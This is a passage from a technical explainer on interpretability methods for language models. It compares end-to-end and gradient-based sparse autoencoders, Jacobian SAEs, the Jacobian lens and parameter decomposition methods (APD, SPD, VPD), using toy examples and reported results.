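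An end-to-end loss can also help with features that several layers build together. In the example of web addresses ($f$) and file paths ($g$), the residual stream after layer 5 contains $f + g$ along one direction, and layer 6 adds $f - g$. Other directions still hold $f$ and $g$ separately. If nothing else uses $g$, an end-to-end SAE between the two layers can read $f$ from those other directions and drop $g$. Layer 6 then receives a stream containing only $f$ and adds another $f$, which gives $2f$, the same result as without the SAE.

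An SAE trained on layer 5's MLP output can't distinguish a web address from a file path, whatever loss it uses, because that output is the same for both. Training on outputs can improve the choice among possible ways to break a site's activations into features, but it can't add information that those activations lack.

### Matching the output by another route

The latent for $f$ also shows a failure in which the output is right but the model no longer computes it in the same way. In the original model, layer 6 cancels the signal that layer 5 wrote for file paths. With the SAE inserted, that signal is missing, so layer 6 has nothing to cancel.

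A more serious case would be an SAE that skips steps in the model's computation. Suppose the stream at layer 10 represents France, and later layers use this to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A latent could write the direction for "Paris" into the stream at layer 10, and the stream would carry it to the end of the model without the later layers needing to look up the capital. A single ReLU layer can't recognise every question this way, but it may recognise the common ones.

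Braun and colleagues found signs of such changes in GPT-2 small. At every later layer, the activations were much further from the originals after an end-to-end SAE than after an ordinary SAE with a similar effect on the output. This was partly because the end-to-end SAE shrank the activations. At layer 6, its reconstructions had on average 31% of the original length, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. Shorter vectors have a smaller sparsity penalty, and shrinking them barely affects the next layer's computation because each layer normalises its input. But the outputs of later layers are then added to a much shorter vector, so they make up a larger share of the sum. Correcting for length reduced the gap between the two kinds of SAE but did not close it.

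The researchers therefore tried a second loss, which also compares the activations at later layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{N - \ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{N-1} \left\| \hat{a}^{k} - a^{k} \right\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers, the SAE is at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{a}^k$ and $a^k$ are the activations at layer $k$ with and without the SAE. In the Paris example, the new term would penalise the SAE because "Paris" appears in the stream too early.

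The term partly brings back the old problem, though. In model B, both ages stay in the residual stream after layer 20, so an SAE that has to match the stream at later layers must preserve both. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term may lead the SAE to learn less important features. The size of this effect depends on $\beta$, which they set to 2.5 for layers 2 and 6 and to 0.05 for layer 10.

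### Fewer latents for the same performance

For a direct comparison, the researchers chose three SAEs at layer 6 that worsened GPT-2's predictions by similar amounts. Without an SAE, GPT-2's loss was 3.139.

| The SAE's training matches | L0 | Live latents | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

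The ordinary SAE needed at least about twice as many active latents to match the end-to-end versions on the model's loss. With the same number of active latents, both end-to-end versions raised that loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary SAEs a larger dictionary or twice as much data barely helped. All three kinds took the same vectors as input, so the difference must come from the training loss.

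The directions differed too. Most latents from the purely output-trained SAE had no close match in the ordinary one, and some were very dissimilar to everything in it. They also changed a lot with the random seed, which suggests that many different dictionaries can produce the same output. With the term for later layers, the latents were stable between seeds and much closer to ordinary latents, apart from a distinct group that matched nothing in the ordinary SAE. (Braun and colleagues found ordinary SAEs stable as well, although Paulo and Belrose later found that they become less so as dictionaries grow.)

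Ordinary SAEs also split features more finely. At layer 6, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the SAE trained on the output and later layers had latents for "by" or "from" in many contexts. Automated description scores were about the same at equal L0.

At layer 10, the ordinary SAE used hundreds of latents partly to represent variation that hardly affects GPT-2's output. It had a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from the direction in which activations vary most. The SAE trained on the output and later layers had only two latents in that region, and it reproduced this direction poorly except at the first token. To test whether the direction mattered elsewhere, Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along it, at every position after the first, with a value from other text. This changed the model's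 output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than the same replacement did for any of the next 29 principal components.

However, individual latents from end-to-end training do not affect the output more strongly than ordinary ones. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* by moving activations along the directions of various SAEs and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. End-to-end training may mostly remove latents that have little effect on the output, or find combinations that work well together.

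### A small correction or different features

Later work makes the gap look easier to close. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trained SAEs on reconstruction error alone for most of 500 million tokens, then added the KL divergence for the last 25 million. On Gemma 2 2B, this matched or beat end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels and did worse at the fourth, where the SAE could use only 20 latents per token.

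Several other fixes, such as a small trainable layer after the SAE, gave much of the same improvement, but combining them added little. Even a rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights, which shifts all the latents along a few shared directions, gave more than half of the improvement. Such a small correction could not have done so much if thousands of latents had been wrong in unrelated ways. Karvonen concludes that ordinary training finds meaningful features and leaves an error that is easy to correct.

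But SAEs that used the combined loss throughout training did notably worse on several SAEBench tests than SAEs with similar effects on the model's predictions. Karvonen suggests that the combined-loss SAEs may have found fundamentally different features. The lower scores are not strong evidence that these features are worse, because Chanin advised against using two of those tests, and even random directions do fairly well on a third, RAVEL. As Karvonen notes, the metrics give higher scores to latents that people find easy to interpret, and the model's own features may not be easy to interpret.

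Karvonen also compared the combined loss with KL divergence alone. The effect on predictions was nearly the same, but KL divergence alone gave much worse reconstructions. A good match at the output is therefore weak evidence that the activations are reconstructed accurately. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering (2026)* uses this kind of output comparison to evaluate cross-layer latents. It also removes the largest active latents and measures how much more the output changes. This second test can show whether the output depends on those latents, but not whether it does so through the model's usual computation.

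### What gradients add

End-to-end training runs the later layers for every example. Using the gradient instead takes less compute. The gradient gives the rate at which some later quantity changes with each coordinate of the activation.

In the earlier network that computes $x^2$ from three neurons, the output weights were (1, 2, 2), and no analysis of the activations alone could be relied on to find them. The gradient finds them immediately. Any later quantity $q$ depends on the neurons only through the output $o = a_1 + 2a_2 + 2a_3$, so

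$$\nabla_a q = \frac{dq}{do}\,(1, 2, 2)$$

If $q$ is the squared difference between the output and a target of 10, then at $o = 9$ the gradient is (−2, −4, −4). Other inputs can change the gradient's length or reverse its direction, but it always lies on the same line. Likewise, gradients in model B are always multiples of (1, −1), while those in model A point along one age or the other.

The size of an error can be a poor guide to its effect. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of changing GPT-2's activations could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the direction of the change. Gradients generally predicted the effect much better than the size of the change did, especially for small changes and later layers.

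A gradient doesn't show which directions the activations use. A model may respond strongly to a direction that ordinary text never produces, so a decomposition needs information from both gradients and activations. *The Local Interaction Basis (2024)* describes one attempt, which drops directions that don't affect the output and aligns the rest with the singular vectors of the Jacobian between neighbouring layers. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each value in one layer changes with each value in the other. Its singular vectors pair input directions with output directions, so that each input direction affects only its partner. The method isolated the relevant features in two toy models, one for modular addition and one for images. It did not work well on GPT-2 small or a tiny model trained on stories, where the interactions stayed fairly dense and the features were no easier to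 interpret than those from PCA. One reason may be that a basis has no more directions than the space has dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition.

### Sparse attributions

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team proposed building gradients into an SAE, which has no such limit on the number of directions. The team suggested that a feature has two sides. It represents something about the input, and it acts on the output, and both should be sparse. If $g$ is the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation $x$, then $g \cdot d_i$ is the gradient for latent $i$, and $z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$, its *attribution*, estimates how much the latent contributes to the loss. Attribution dictionary learning adds two terms to the usual loss:

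$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| + \alpha \sum_i |z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)| + \beta\,|(x - \hat{x}) \cdot g|$$

The third term favours dictionaries in which few latents matter for any one prediction. Suppose Ann is 40 and Bob is 5. One dictionary has a latent for each age, and the other has latents for the difference and sum of the ages, along (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly.

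| Penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ | Separate ages | Difference and sum |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 45 | 56.6 |
| Attributions in model B, with gradient (0.1, −0.1) | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Attributions in model A when it needs Bob's age, with gradient (0, 0.1) | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The activation penalty is lower for separate ages in both models. The attribution penalty is lower for what each model uses, which is the separate ages in model A and their difference in model B.

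The last term penalises errors that affect the prediction. In model B, errors of (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same squared length, but (1, 1) leaves the difference unchanged and adds nothing to this term, while (1, −1) adds $0.2\beta$.

The team tried this briefly on a one-layer transformer and found latents about as good as the usual ones. They did not consider the result decisive. A one-layer model is a weak test because it has little later computation for the gradient to reflect. Training may also be difficult. One researcher who had penalised attributions in a project on decomposing weights found the optimisation painful and very sensitive to its settings, but said that a standard SAE might behave better.

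Olmo and colleagues also found that gradients in the loss tended to be unstable and expensive, so they used them only to choose which latents stay active. Their gradient SAE is a top-k SAE that ranks latents by

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\, |g \cdot d_i|$$

and is still trained to reconstruct the activation. With their $\beta$ of 100,000, a latent with activation 3 and gradient 0.00001 scores 6, while one with activation 1 and gradient 0.0001 scores 11. The second latent stays even though it contributes less to the reconstruction.

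On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, these SAEs harmed the model's predictions slightly less than ordinary top-k SAEs did, and at an L0 of 32 they had fewer dead latents (34% against 43%). The difference was larger in steering, where adding a latent's direction raised the probability of the tokens it pointed towards by more than five times as much on average, mainly because fewer latents had no effect. However, the test chose those tokens by applying the model's final matrix directly to the latent's direction, so it may undervalue latents whose directions later layers transform. The gradient also depends on the token that comes next, so which latents are active can depend on text the model has not yet received. This is a drawback if the latents are meant to describe how the model makes its prediction.

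### Sparse maps through an MLP

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, considered the effects of features across only one MLP. They trained one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, and penalised connections between the two sets of latents. Transcoders replace the MLP with a sparse approximation, whereas this method keeps the original MLP and learns latents that give a simple description of its behaviour.

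Let $J_{ij}$ be the rate at which output latent $i$ changes with input latent $j$ when the signal passes through the first SAE's decoder, the MLP and the second SAE's encoder. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

where $x$ and $y$ are now the MLP's input and output, and each SAE keeps its $k$ largest latents. For an MLP that computes the difference between two ages, separate latents for the ages have a total of 1 + 1 = 2 in the last sum. Latents for the difference and the sum have 1.41 + 0, so the penalty favours them.

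The full matrix would have about a billion entries per token, but only $k^2$ of them, or 1,024 when $k = 32$, involve active latents. Computing only these entries, with a formula that avoids repeated backward passes, kept the training time for a pair of these SAEs to about twice that of one ordinary SAE.

In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the method greatly reduced the number of large connections. At a moderate $\lambda$, this barely affected how well the SAEs preserved the model's predictions, and the latents were about as easy to describe as those of ordinary SAEs. So some dictionaries fit the MLP's computation much better than others that reconstruct the activations almost equally well, and ordinary training doesn't find the better ones.

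The researchers repeated the experiment on models with random weights. Connections were sparser in trained models, and the Jacobian penalty helped more in those models. This result is more encouraging than the earlier one on description scores, which differed little between trained and random models. Even ordinary SAEs had somewhat sparser connections in the trained model, so their latents fit the next computation slightly better than chance without being trained to.

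Since a Jacobian describes only small changes, the researchers also tested a larger one by subtracting 1 from input latents, whose median value was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the output latent changed by almost exactly what the Jacobian predicted. Many predictions were presumably close to zero, which would make agreement easier. The test changed one latent at a time, so it can't rule out cases where two latents together have an effect that neither has alone.

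The penalty doesn't solve the problem of composed latents either. Suppose an MLP passes on colour and shape separately. For a red square, latents for "red" and "square" each have one connection of strength 1, for a total of 2. A single latent for "red square" has two connections of strength 0.71, for a total of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the composed latent, even though a composed dictionary needs many more connections overall, because it counts only the connections active on each token.

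Farnik and colleagues applied the method only to single MLPs of the type in GPT-2, not to the gated MLPs common in newer models. The method also doesn't account for anything after the MLP's output, so a latent can have a few clean connections to outputs that no later layer uses.

### Directions for words the model might say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, defines directions entirely by their later effects. Its method, the Jacobian lens, involves no SAE. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the Jacobian from the residual stream there to the final stream, at the same token position and all later ones:

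$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

$J_\ell$ is averaged over a thousand prompts. Multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along the direction for "France" makes the model, on average, more likely to output "France" at that position or a later one.

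When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the model's middle layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Anthropic reports that activity along the directions the lens reads is smaller than other activity in the residual stream but has a causal role in reasoning tasks. An ordinary SAE's loss gives little weight to such small components, however important they are.

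The lens finds only part of the computation. The model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts when these representations were suppressed, so those abilities must rely largely on other directions. The basic method covers only single-token concepts, and its results were mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. Averaging can also hide a direction whose effect depends on context. If a direction raises the score for "red" by 2 in half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero.

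### The choice of output and text

All these methods require choosing which later effects count. Farnik and colleagues use one MLP's output, Braun and colleagues use the next-token probabilities, and the Jacobian lens uses the token scores at the current and later positions. A feature can matter by one of these measures and not by another.

The choice of text matters just as much. Suppose a feature for dangerous chemicals is active in a thousand passages but changes the model's answer in only one, where someone asks for instructions. An ordinary SAE can learn the feature from all thousand passages, but an SAE trained only on outputs has just that one example and might leave the feature out. Someone monitoring a model may particularly want to find features like this, which the model computes but rarely uses.

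*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify? (2026)* proves that recorded activations and outputs can be compatible with any value for the estimated effect of an intervention that leaves the space the activations span. For example, suppose every recorded activation has the form $(u, 0)$ and the output is $u$. The later layers might compute $u$ or $u + 5v$, where $v$ is the second coordinate. Adding $(0, 1)$ would then change the output by 0 or by 5, and no amount of such data could distinguish the two cases, but running the model with the change would.

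## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

In the example of Ann's and Bob's ages, the two models have the same activations at layer 20 but different weights above it, so a researcher can tell the models apart by studying their weights. One way to study the weights is parameter decomposition, which splits them into components so that the network needs only a few components on any one input.

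### One component in several layers

Write all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, $\theta^*$. A component $P_c$ is another list of the same length, and the components add up to the original:

$$\theta^* = \sum_c P_c$$

The list covers every layer, so a component can have non-zero entries in several layers, and researchers don't have to choose a site as they do with an SAE. In the example of web addresses ($f$) and file paths ($g$), one component could hold the weights that write $f$ in layers 5 and 6, and another could hold those that write $g$ in layer 5 and $-g$ in layer 6. For a web address, the first component alone gives the correct total of $2f$.

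*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which trains components with three losses. One of these, the faithfulness loss, is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. Components can be faithful in this sense without matching the model's steps. For instance, one could take a hundred unrelated networks, each good at one of the model's tasks, and add a last component equal to the original weights minus the sum of those networks. The components would then sum exactly to the original weights, and one component would be enough for each task, but the components would reveal nothing about the original network.

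To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues would like to be able to remove the components an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. Checking every combination is impossible, so APD estimates each component's importance from gradients. It keeps the $k$ components with the largest estimates, adds them up to get a reduced set of weights $\kappa(x)$, and runs the network again. The minimality loss is the difference $D$ between the two outputs:

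$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f(x \mid \theta^*),\; f(x \mid \kappa(x))\big)$$

In some experiments they also compared hidden activations, because components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

The simplicity loss concerns rank. A weight matrix of rank one reads along a single direction and writes along a single direction, and a matrix of rank five needs five such pairs. APD penalises the active components for their total rank over all layers, using a smooth substitute calculated from singular values:

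$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}} \; \sum_{\ell, m} |\lambda_{c,\ell,m}|^p, \qquad p < 1$$

where $\lambda_{c,\ell,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in weight matrix $\ell$.

The last two losses approximate the number of bits it takes to list the active components. With $C$ components, naming one takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and each unit of rank takes another $\alpha$ bits. Suppose $C$ is 1,024, $\alpha$ is 8, and two rank-one pieces are in layers 5 and 6. As separate components they take 10 + 8 = 18 bits each, or 36 when the network uses both. As one component they take 10 + 16 = 26 bits whenever the network uses either. Merging them gives a shorter description if the network uses both on more than 44% of the inputs where it uses at least one. The losses therefore group pieces that the network uses together, whichever layers they are in.

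### Functions spread over two layers

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct components they knew. One network compresses 40 features into 10 dimensions and reconstructs them, using one column of its weight matrix for each feature. The components that APD learned pointed almost exactly along these columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6% too short. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition could have found at most 10 components.

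Their main test of computation across layers used a network with two MLPs, a residual stream and no attention. The network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and has to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each number $x_i$. The two MLPs have 25 neurons each, which makes 50 neurons for 100 functions, so the functions have to share neurons. A correct decomposition has one component per function.

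To see which neurons compute a function, the researchers multiplied how strongly each neuron reads input $i$ by how strongly it writes to output $i$. APD mostly learned components for single functions, and these used much the same neurons in both MLPs as the trained network did. Removing the component for the active input changed the output a lot, while removing half of the other components barely changed it. The results were less clean than for a similar network with one MLP, because more components covered two functions and some functions needed several components. Limiting each component to rank one in each layer largely solved both problems.

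This network is also evidence that gradient descent can produce cross-layer superposition, at least when neurons are scarce and no function needs two steps. The researchers fixed the embedding but trained the MLPs, and training spread functions across both MLPs, although each could have handled its own share of the inputs. It is less clear how such networks compute more functions than they have neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that their networks depend less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, and Shi and colleagues list the question as disputed.

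For a stricter test, the researchers set a network's weights by hand. The network receives a number $x$ and four switches, each on 5% of the time, and adds up the functions whose switches are on. Each function is a sum of a sine and a cosine, which ten neurons approximate with straight segments. The researchers chose these ten neurons at random, usually from both MLPs, and used no neuron for more than one function. A function's value is complete only after the second MLP.

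The correct decomposition has four components. In the published run, APD matched the network's output almost perfectly, and each component mostly contained one function. But some weights ended up in the wrong component, and some weights that are zero in the network were not zero in the components. The researchers also say they picked this run from many and that small changes to the settings gave very different results.

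One possible cause is that APD has a slight bias against components that span layers, although it can still find them. When a rank-one computation is spread over two layers instead of one, its total rank rises from 1 to 2, which increases its simplicity penalty. Braun and colleagues would have preferred a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how computation is divided among layers, but had not found one.

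### Small circuits inside a large network

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's mechanisms add up in weight space. They would do so in a theoretical picture called circuits in superposition, which Braun and colleagues take from 2024 work by Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel. The picture extends the construction for pairwise ANDs from simple logic gates to whole circuits.

Suppose thousands of small networks each do one task and tolerate a little noise in their hidden activations. If each input requires only a few of the tasks, one large network can do all the tasks with roughly as many parameters as the small networks have in total. Within the large network, the small networks use overlapping sets of neurons and directions. The unused ones add some noise, but not enough to disturb the ones in use.

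The capacity of the large network depends on its parameters, not its neurons. If it has $d_0$ dimensions in the residual stream and $d_1$ neurons per MLP, and each small network needs $m$ dimensions and $n$ neurons per layer, it can hold on the order of

$$\frac{d_0\, d_1}{m\, n}$$

small networks. With 1,000 dimensions, 4,000 neurons, $m$ = 10 and $n$ = 20, this gives 20,000, leaving out constant factors. If each small network had its own neurons, there would be room for only 200.

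The small networks' layers need not correspond to the large network's layers. As in the network of pairwise ANDs, neurons from many layers of the large network could jointly implement a single MLP from a small one. The circuits also need not use one direction per feature. But however they are arranged, each circuit takes up some of the large network's parameters, so there can't be more independent circuits than parameters. The weights therefore have no superposition in the sense that activations do, where features can outnumber dimensions, and this is a good reason to look for units in the weights.

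This is a constructed example, and nobody has shown that trained language models work this way. The toy networks roughly satisfy the assumption that mechanisms add together, but Braun and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether larger networks do.

### From whole networks to single matrices

APD was too computationally demanding for language models. Each component is as large as the network, so if the number of components grows in proportion to the network's size, memory use grows with the square of that size. Braun and colleagues replied that training SAEs on every layer and then connecting them is also computationally demanding, and that more efficient versions of APD should be possible. They also conceded that APD often needed extensive tuning. A small $k$ made components cover several functions, while a large $k$ split functions between components.

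*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes SPD, a successor to APD designed to scale better, depend less on tuning and avoid APD's shrinkage. SPD breaks each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, $U_c V_c^\top$, where $V_c$ is the direction a subcomponent reads and $U_c$ the direction it writes. In a language model with 28 million weights outside the embedding, 10,000 components that each span all those weights would take 280 billion numbers. A subcomponent of a matrix between 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons takes only 3,840, the combined length of its two vectors.

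SPD also drops the fixed $k$. A small trained network gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every token. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad m_c \sim \text{Uniform}(g_c, 1)$$

A subcomponent with $g_c$ = 1 always keeps its full size, and one with $g_c$ = 0 may shrink to any size. The loss penalises both high importance values and any change in the model's output, so $g_c$ can be low only where the model works without that subcomponent.

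SPD achieves this saving by restricting each subcomponent to a single matrix in a single layer. Training therefore no longer directly produces units that span layers, and researchers have to assemble them afterwards by grouping subcomponents.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended this approach with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which uses both random multipliers and multipliers that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. In the web-address example, suppose one subcomponent writes $g$ in layer 5, another writes $-g$ in layer 6, and both have importance 0. Random multipliers of 0.6 and 0.5 would leave an error of only $0.1g$, but an adversary would choose 1 and 0, which leaves all of $g$. VPD therefore has to count both subcomponents as important for a file path, even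 though removing them together changes nothing. If they formed one component, VPD could count it as unimportant. As the researchers note, the test is stricter for subcomponents than for whole components.

They applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on a public collection of text. The 24 weight matrices outside the embedding had room for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, the model needed 205 subcomponents per token, or 2.1% of those in use.

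| Subcomponents in the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss as the reduced model. At 12%, the reduced model predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. That is a substantial drop in performance, though replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents recovered only about 10%. The comparison is rough because the two models may not have used their compute equally well.

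When an adversary chooses the multipliers, the KL divergence from the original output grows with the length of the search. It was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160, at which point little of the model's behaviour can be left. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but it is unclear how robust a faithful decomposition should be.

The researchers compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLPs. VPD harmed the model's predictions less for the same number of active parts, under each of three ways of counting them. However, VPD trains on the model's output, while the transcoders had trained on each layer's activations. VPD had no clear advantage when the training objectives matched, although the transcoders did badly whenever the test differed from their training and VPD did not. In a test where a language model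 had to spot the example that did not belong, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder latents once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

The better argument for VPD is that the number of units it uses seems to depend more on the model than on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, which is not true of SAEs. VPD kept between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents in use when its capacity grew eightfold. Transcoders used nearly all of their latents at both 4,000 and 32,000, and many in the larger dictionary were narrower versions of latents in the smaller one. If VPD split one mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one as important, the multipliers would switch some of the others back on and the output would be too large.

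### Do any components span layers?

Within a layer, computation fairly clearly spans attention heads. Every query and key subcomponent in the model's second attention layer (layer 1, counting from 0) spanned multiple heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention in all of them. This supports Jermyn and colleagues' earlier finding that latents confined to one head describe attention poorly.

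There is much less evidence of units that span layers. Bushnaq and colleagues added a method for grouping subcomponents into full components but rarely used it, because most subcomponents made sense on their own. The method found at least one group with subcomponents in both layers 1 and 2. These subcomponents are in the value matrices, which determine what information attention moves, and all of them matter mainly on opening angle brackets.

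The group appeared in a study of the prompt "< u , v", which the model completes with ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing layer 1's relevant attention outputs at the last token lowered this to 0.015, and removing layer 2's lowered it to 0.02, so the prediction needs information about the bracket from both layers. The information that layer 1 brings to the last token also helps layer 2 look for an opening bracket, so the behaviour is partly a multi-step circuit. The researchers removed many subcomponents at once, not just the group, so its members' separate contributions remain unknown.

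The MLPs show a similar pattern. One subcomponent in layer 2 and one in layer 3 both raise the probability of ">". That probability is 0.243 without the layer 2 subcomponent, 0.158 without the layer 3 subcomponent, and 0.046 without either. The two layers seem to build one output together, but the layer 2 subcomponent also feeds the layer 3 MLP. A real model can apparently do both within a single prediction, so whether a feature is in cross-layer superposition may not have a yes-or-no answer.

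### A circuit of six pieces

The same experiments cast doubt on small circuits in general. For "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest subcomponents that preserve this prediction and found six. These form two readable paths, one carrying femaleness from "princess" and one responding to the verb "lost". With only these six, the probability rose from 0.586 to 0.895.

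When an adversary could vary the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for such an adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the word, but in the full model many others suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers find circuits by switching off everything else, as much of the literature does. An adversary can also create combinations that the model would never produce, so 150 may overstate how many subcomponents matter here. The true size of the circuit is uncertain, but a high score for a small circuit is weak evidence that it is faithful to the model.

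Editing the subcomponents is another way to test whether they are real. The researchers took one that is active at the start of emoticons and changed its writing direction so that the model completed them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. *Fine-tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, describes training only selected subcomponents. Results improved once the author restricted training to one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German.

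### What counts as simple, and on which text

In VPD, a subcomponent is simple if it has rank one and matters on few tokens. The second condition is needed because a rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in subcomponents that seemed to do one job when their input was positive and another when it was negative. To discourage such mergers, they added a penalty on how often a subcomponent matters, but they say they are not confident that it is the best choice. A different definition of simplicity could give different subcomponents, much as different sparsity penalties give different SAE latents. Requiring the subcomponents to add up to the real weights narrows the possible decompositions but still allows more than one.

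Researchers also can't tell what a component is for from the weights alone. The direction a subcomponent reads is a list of 768 numbers, and researchers learn that the subcomponent concerns angle brackets by looking at the text on which it matters. VPD also needs text to do the decomposition, since a subcomponent is unimportant only relative to certain inputs. Defenders of parameter decomposition don't dispute this. They argue that data should show which parts of the weights the model uses, while the weights determine what those parts do. In the earlier parabola example, the network computes $2x + 3y$ but only receives points on a curve, and the weights 2 and 3 can be found in the network whatever the shape of the data.

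VPD could still miss mechanisms that the text rarely triggers. It collects whatever its subcomponents fail to reproduce in a remainder for each matrix, which training keeps small and treats as unimportant. Leaving out the remainders raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, but a mechanism that matters once in ten million tokens would barely change that average.

In a post with the same title as the paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team writes that the approach is now more or less ready for models people care about, but nobody has yet published a decomposition of one. The model VPD has decomposed has only four layers, which leaves little room for a circuit to span many. Gemma Scope 2 already provides SAEs for a model about 400 times as large.

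## Whether a transformer has one basis of features

Researchers often speak of a model's "feature basis", as if one list of units underlies everything the model computes. In linear algebra, a basis is a set of directions that gives each vector exactly one set of coordinates. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions can't be a basis in this sense. In the earlier toy dictionary, the three directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) add up to zero, so the vector (2, 0) has the coordinates (2, 0, 0), but also (3, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2).

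Choosing one set of coordinates therefore requires another criterion. One option is sparsity, which selects (2, 0, 0) because it has the fewest non-zero entries. Another is to select the coordinates that later layers compute with.

### When sparsity gives a unique answer

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) starts from the "spark condition", which a dictionary meets at level $k$ if no two codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries give the same vector. The toy dictionary meets the condition for $k = 1$ but fails it for $k = 2$ if entries may be negative, because (2, 0, 0) and (0, −2, −2) both give (2, 0).

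The spark condition makes the coordinates unique for a given dictionary, but a different dictionary might fit the data equally well. To rule that out, the data must contain enough different combinations of features. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that constructs a sufficient set of examples, with

$$n = k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

members for a dictionary of $m$ latents. Any two dictionaries that meet the spark condition and reproduce all these examples exactly, with at most $k$ active latents each, are the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. For 16,384 latents and $k = 2$, $n$ is about 36 quadrillion. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but real SAEs also don't reproduce their data exactly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about them.

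A newer theorem, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), allows the size and sparsity of the dictionary to vary. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a well-behaved dictionary, and that the features occur in all combinations and with varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other well-behaved dictionary of the same size and sparsity reproduces the activations exactly, and no well-behaved dictionary can do so with fewer than $K$ active latents. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ active latents on some input.

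The requirement that strengths vary matters for composed latents such as "red square". If red and square always have strength 1, a single "red square" latent can replace the separate latents for red and square. But if red has strength 1 and square has strength 2 in one object, and the strengths are swapped in another, no single direction fits both objects, so one latent can't replace the two.

Both theorems use only the activations, so they would give the same result for the two models that store Ann's and Bob's ages identically but compute with different quantities. Even if sparsity makes the features of the activations unique, the model may not compute with those features.

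### The same direction at two layers

The residual stream has the same coordinates at every layer, but the meaning of a direction can change between layers. Suppose the stream before layer 6 is $(F, 0)$, where $F$ is 1 for French text. Layer 6 adds $(Q - F, F)$, where $Q$ is 1 for a question, so the stream afterwards is $(Q, F)$. The direction $(1, 0)$ represents French before layer 6 and questions after it.

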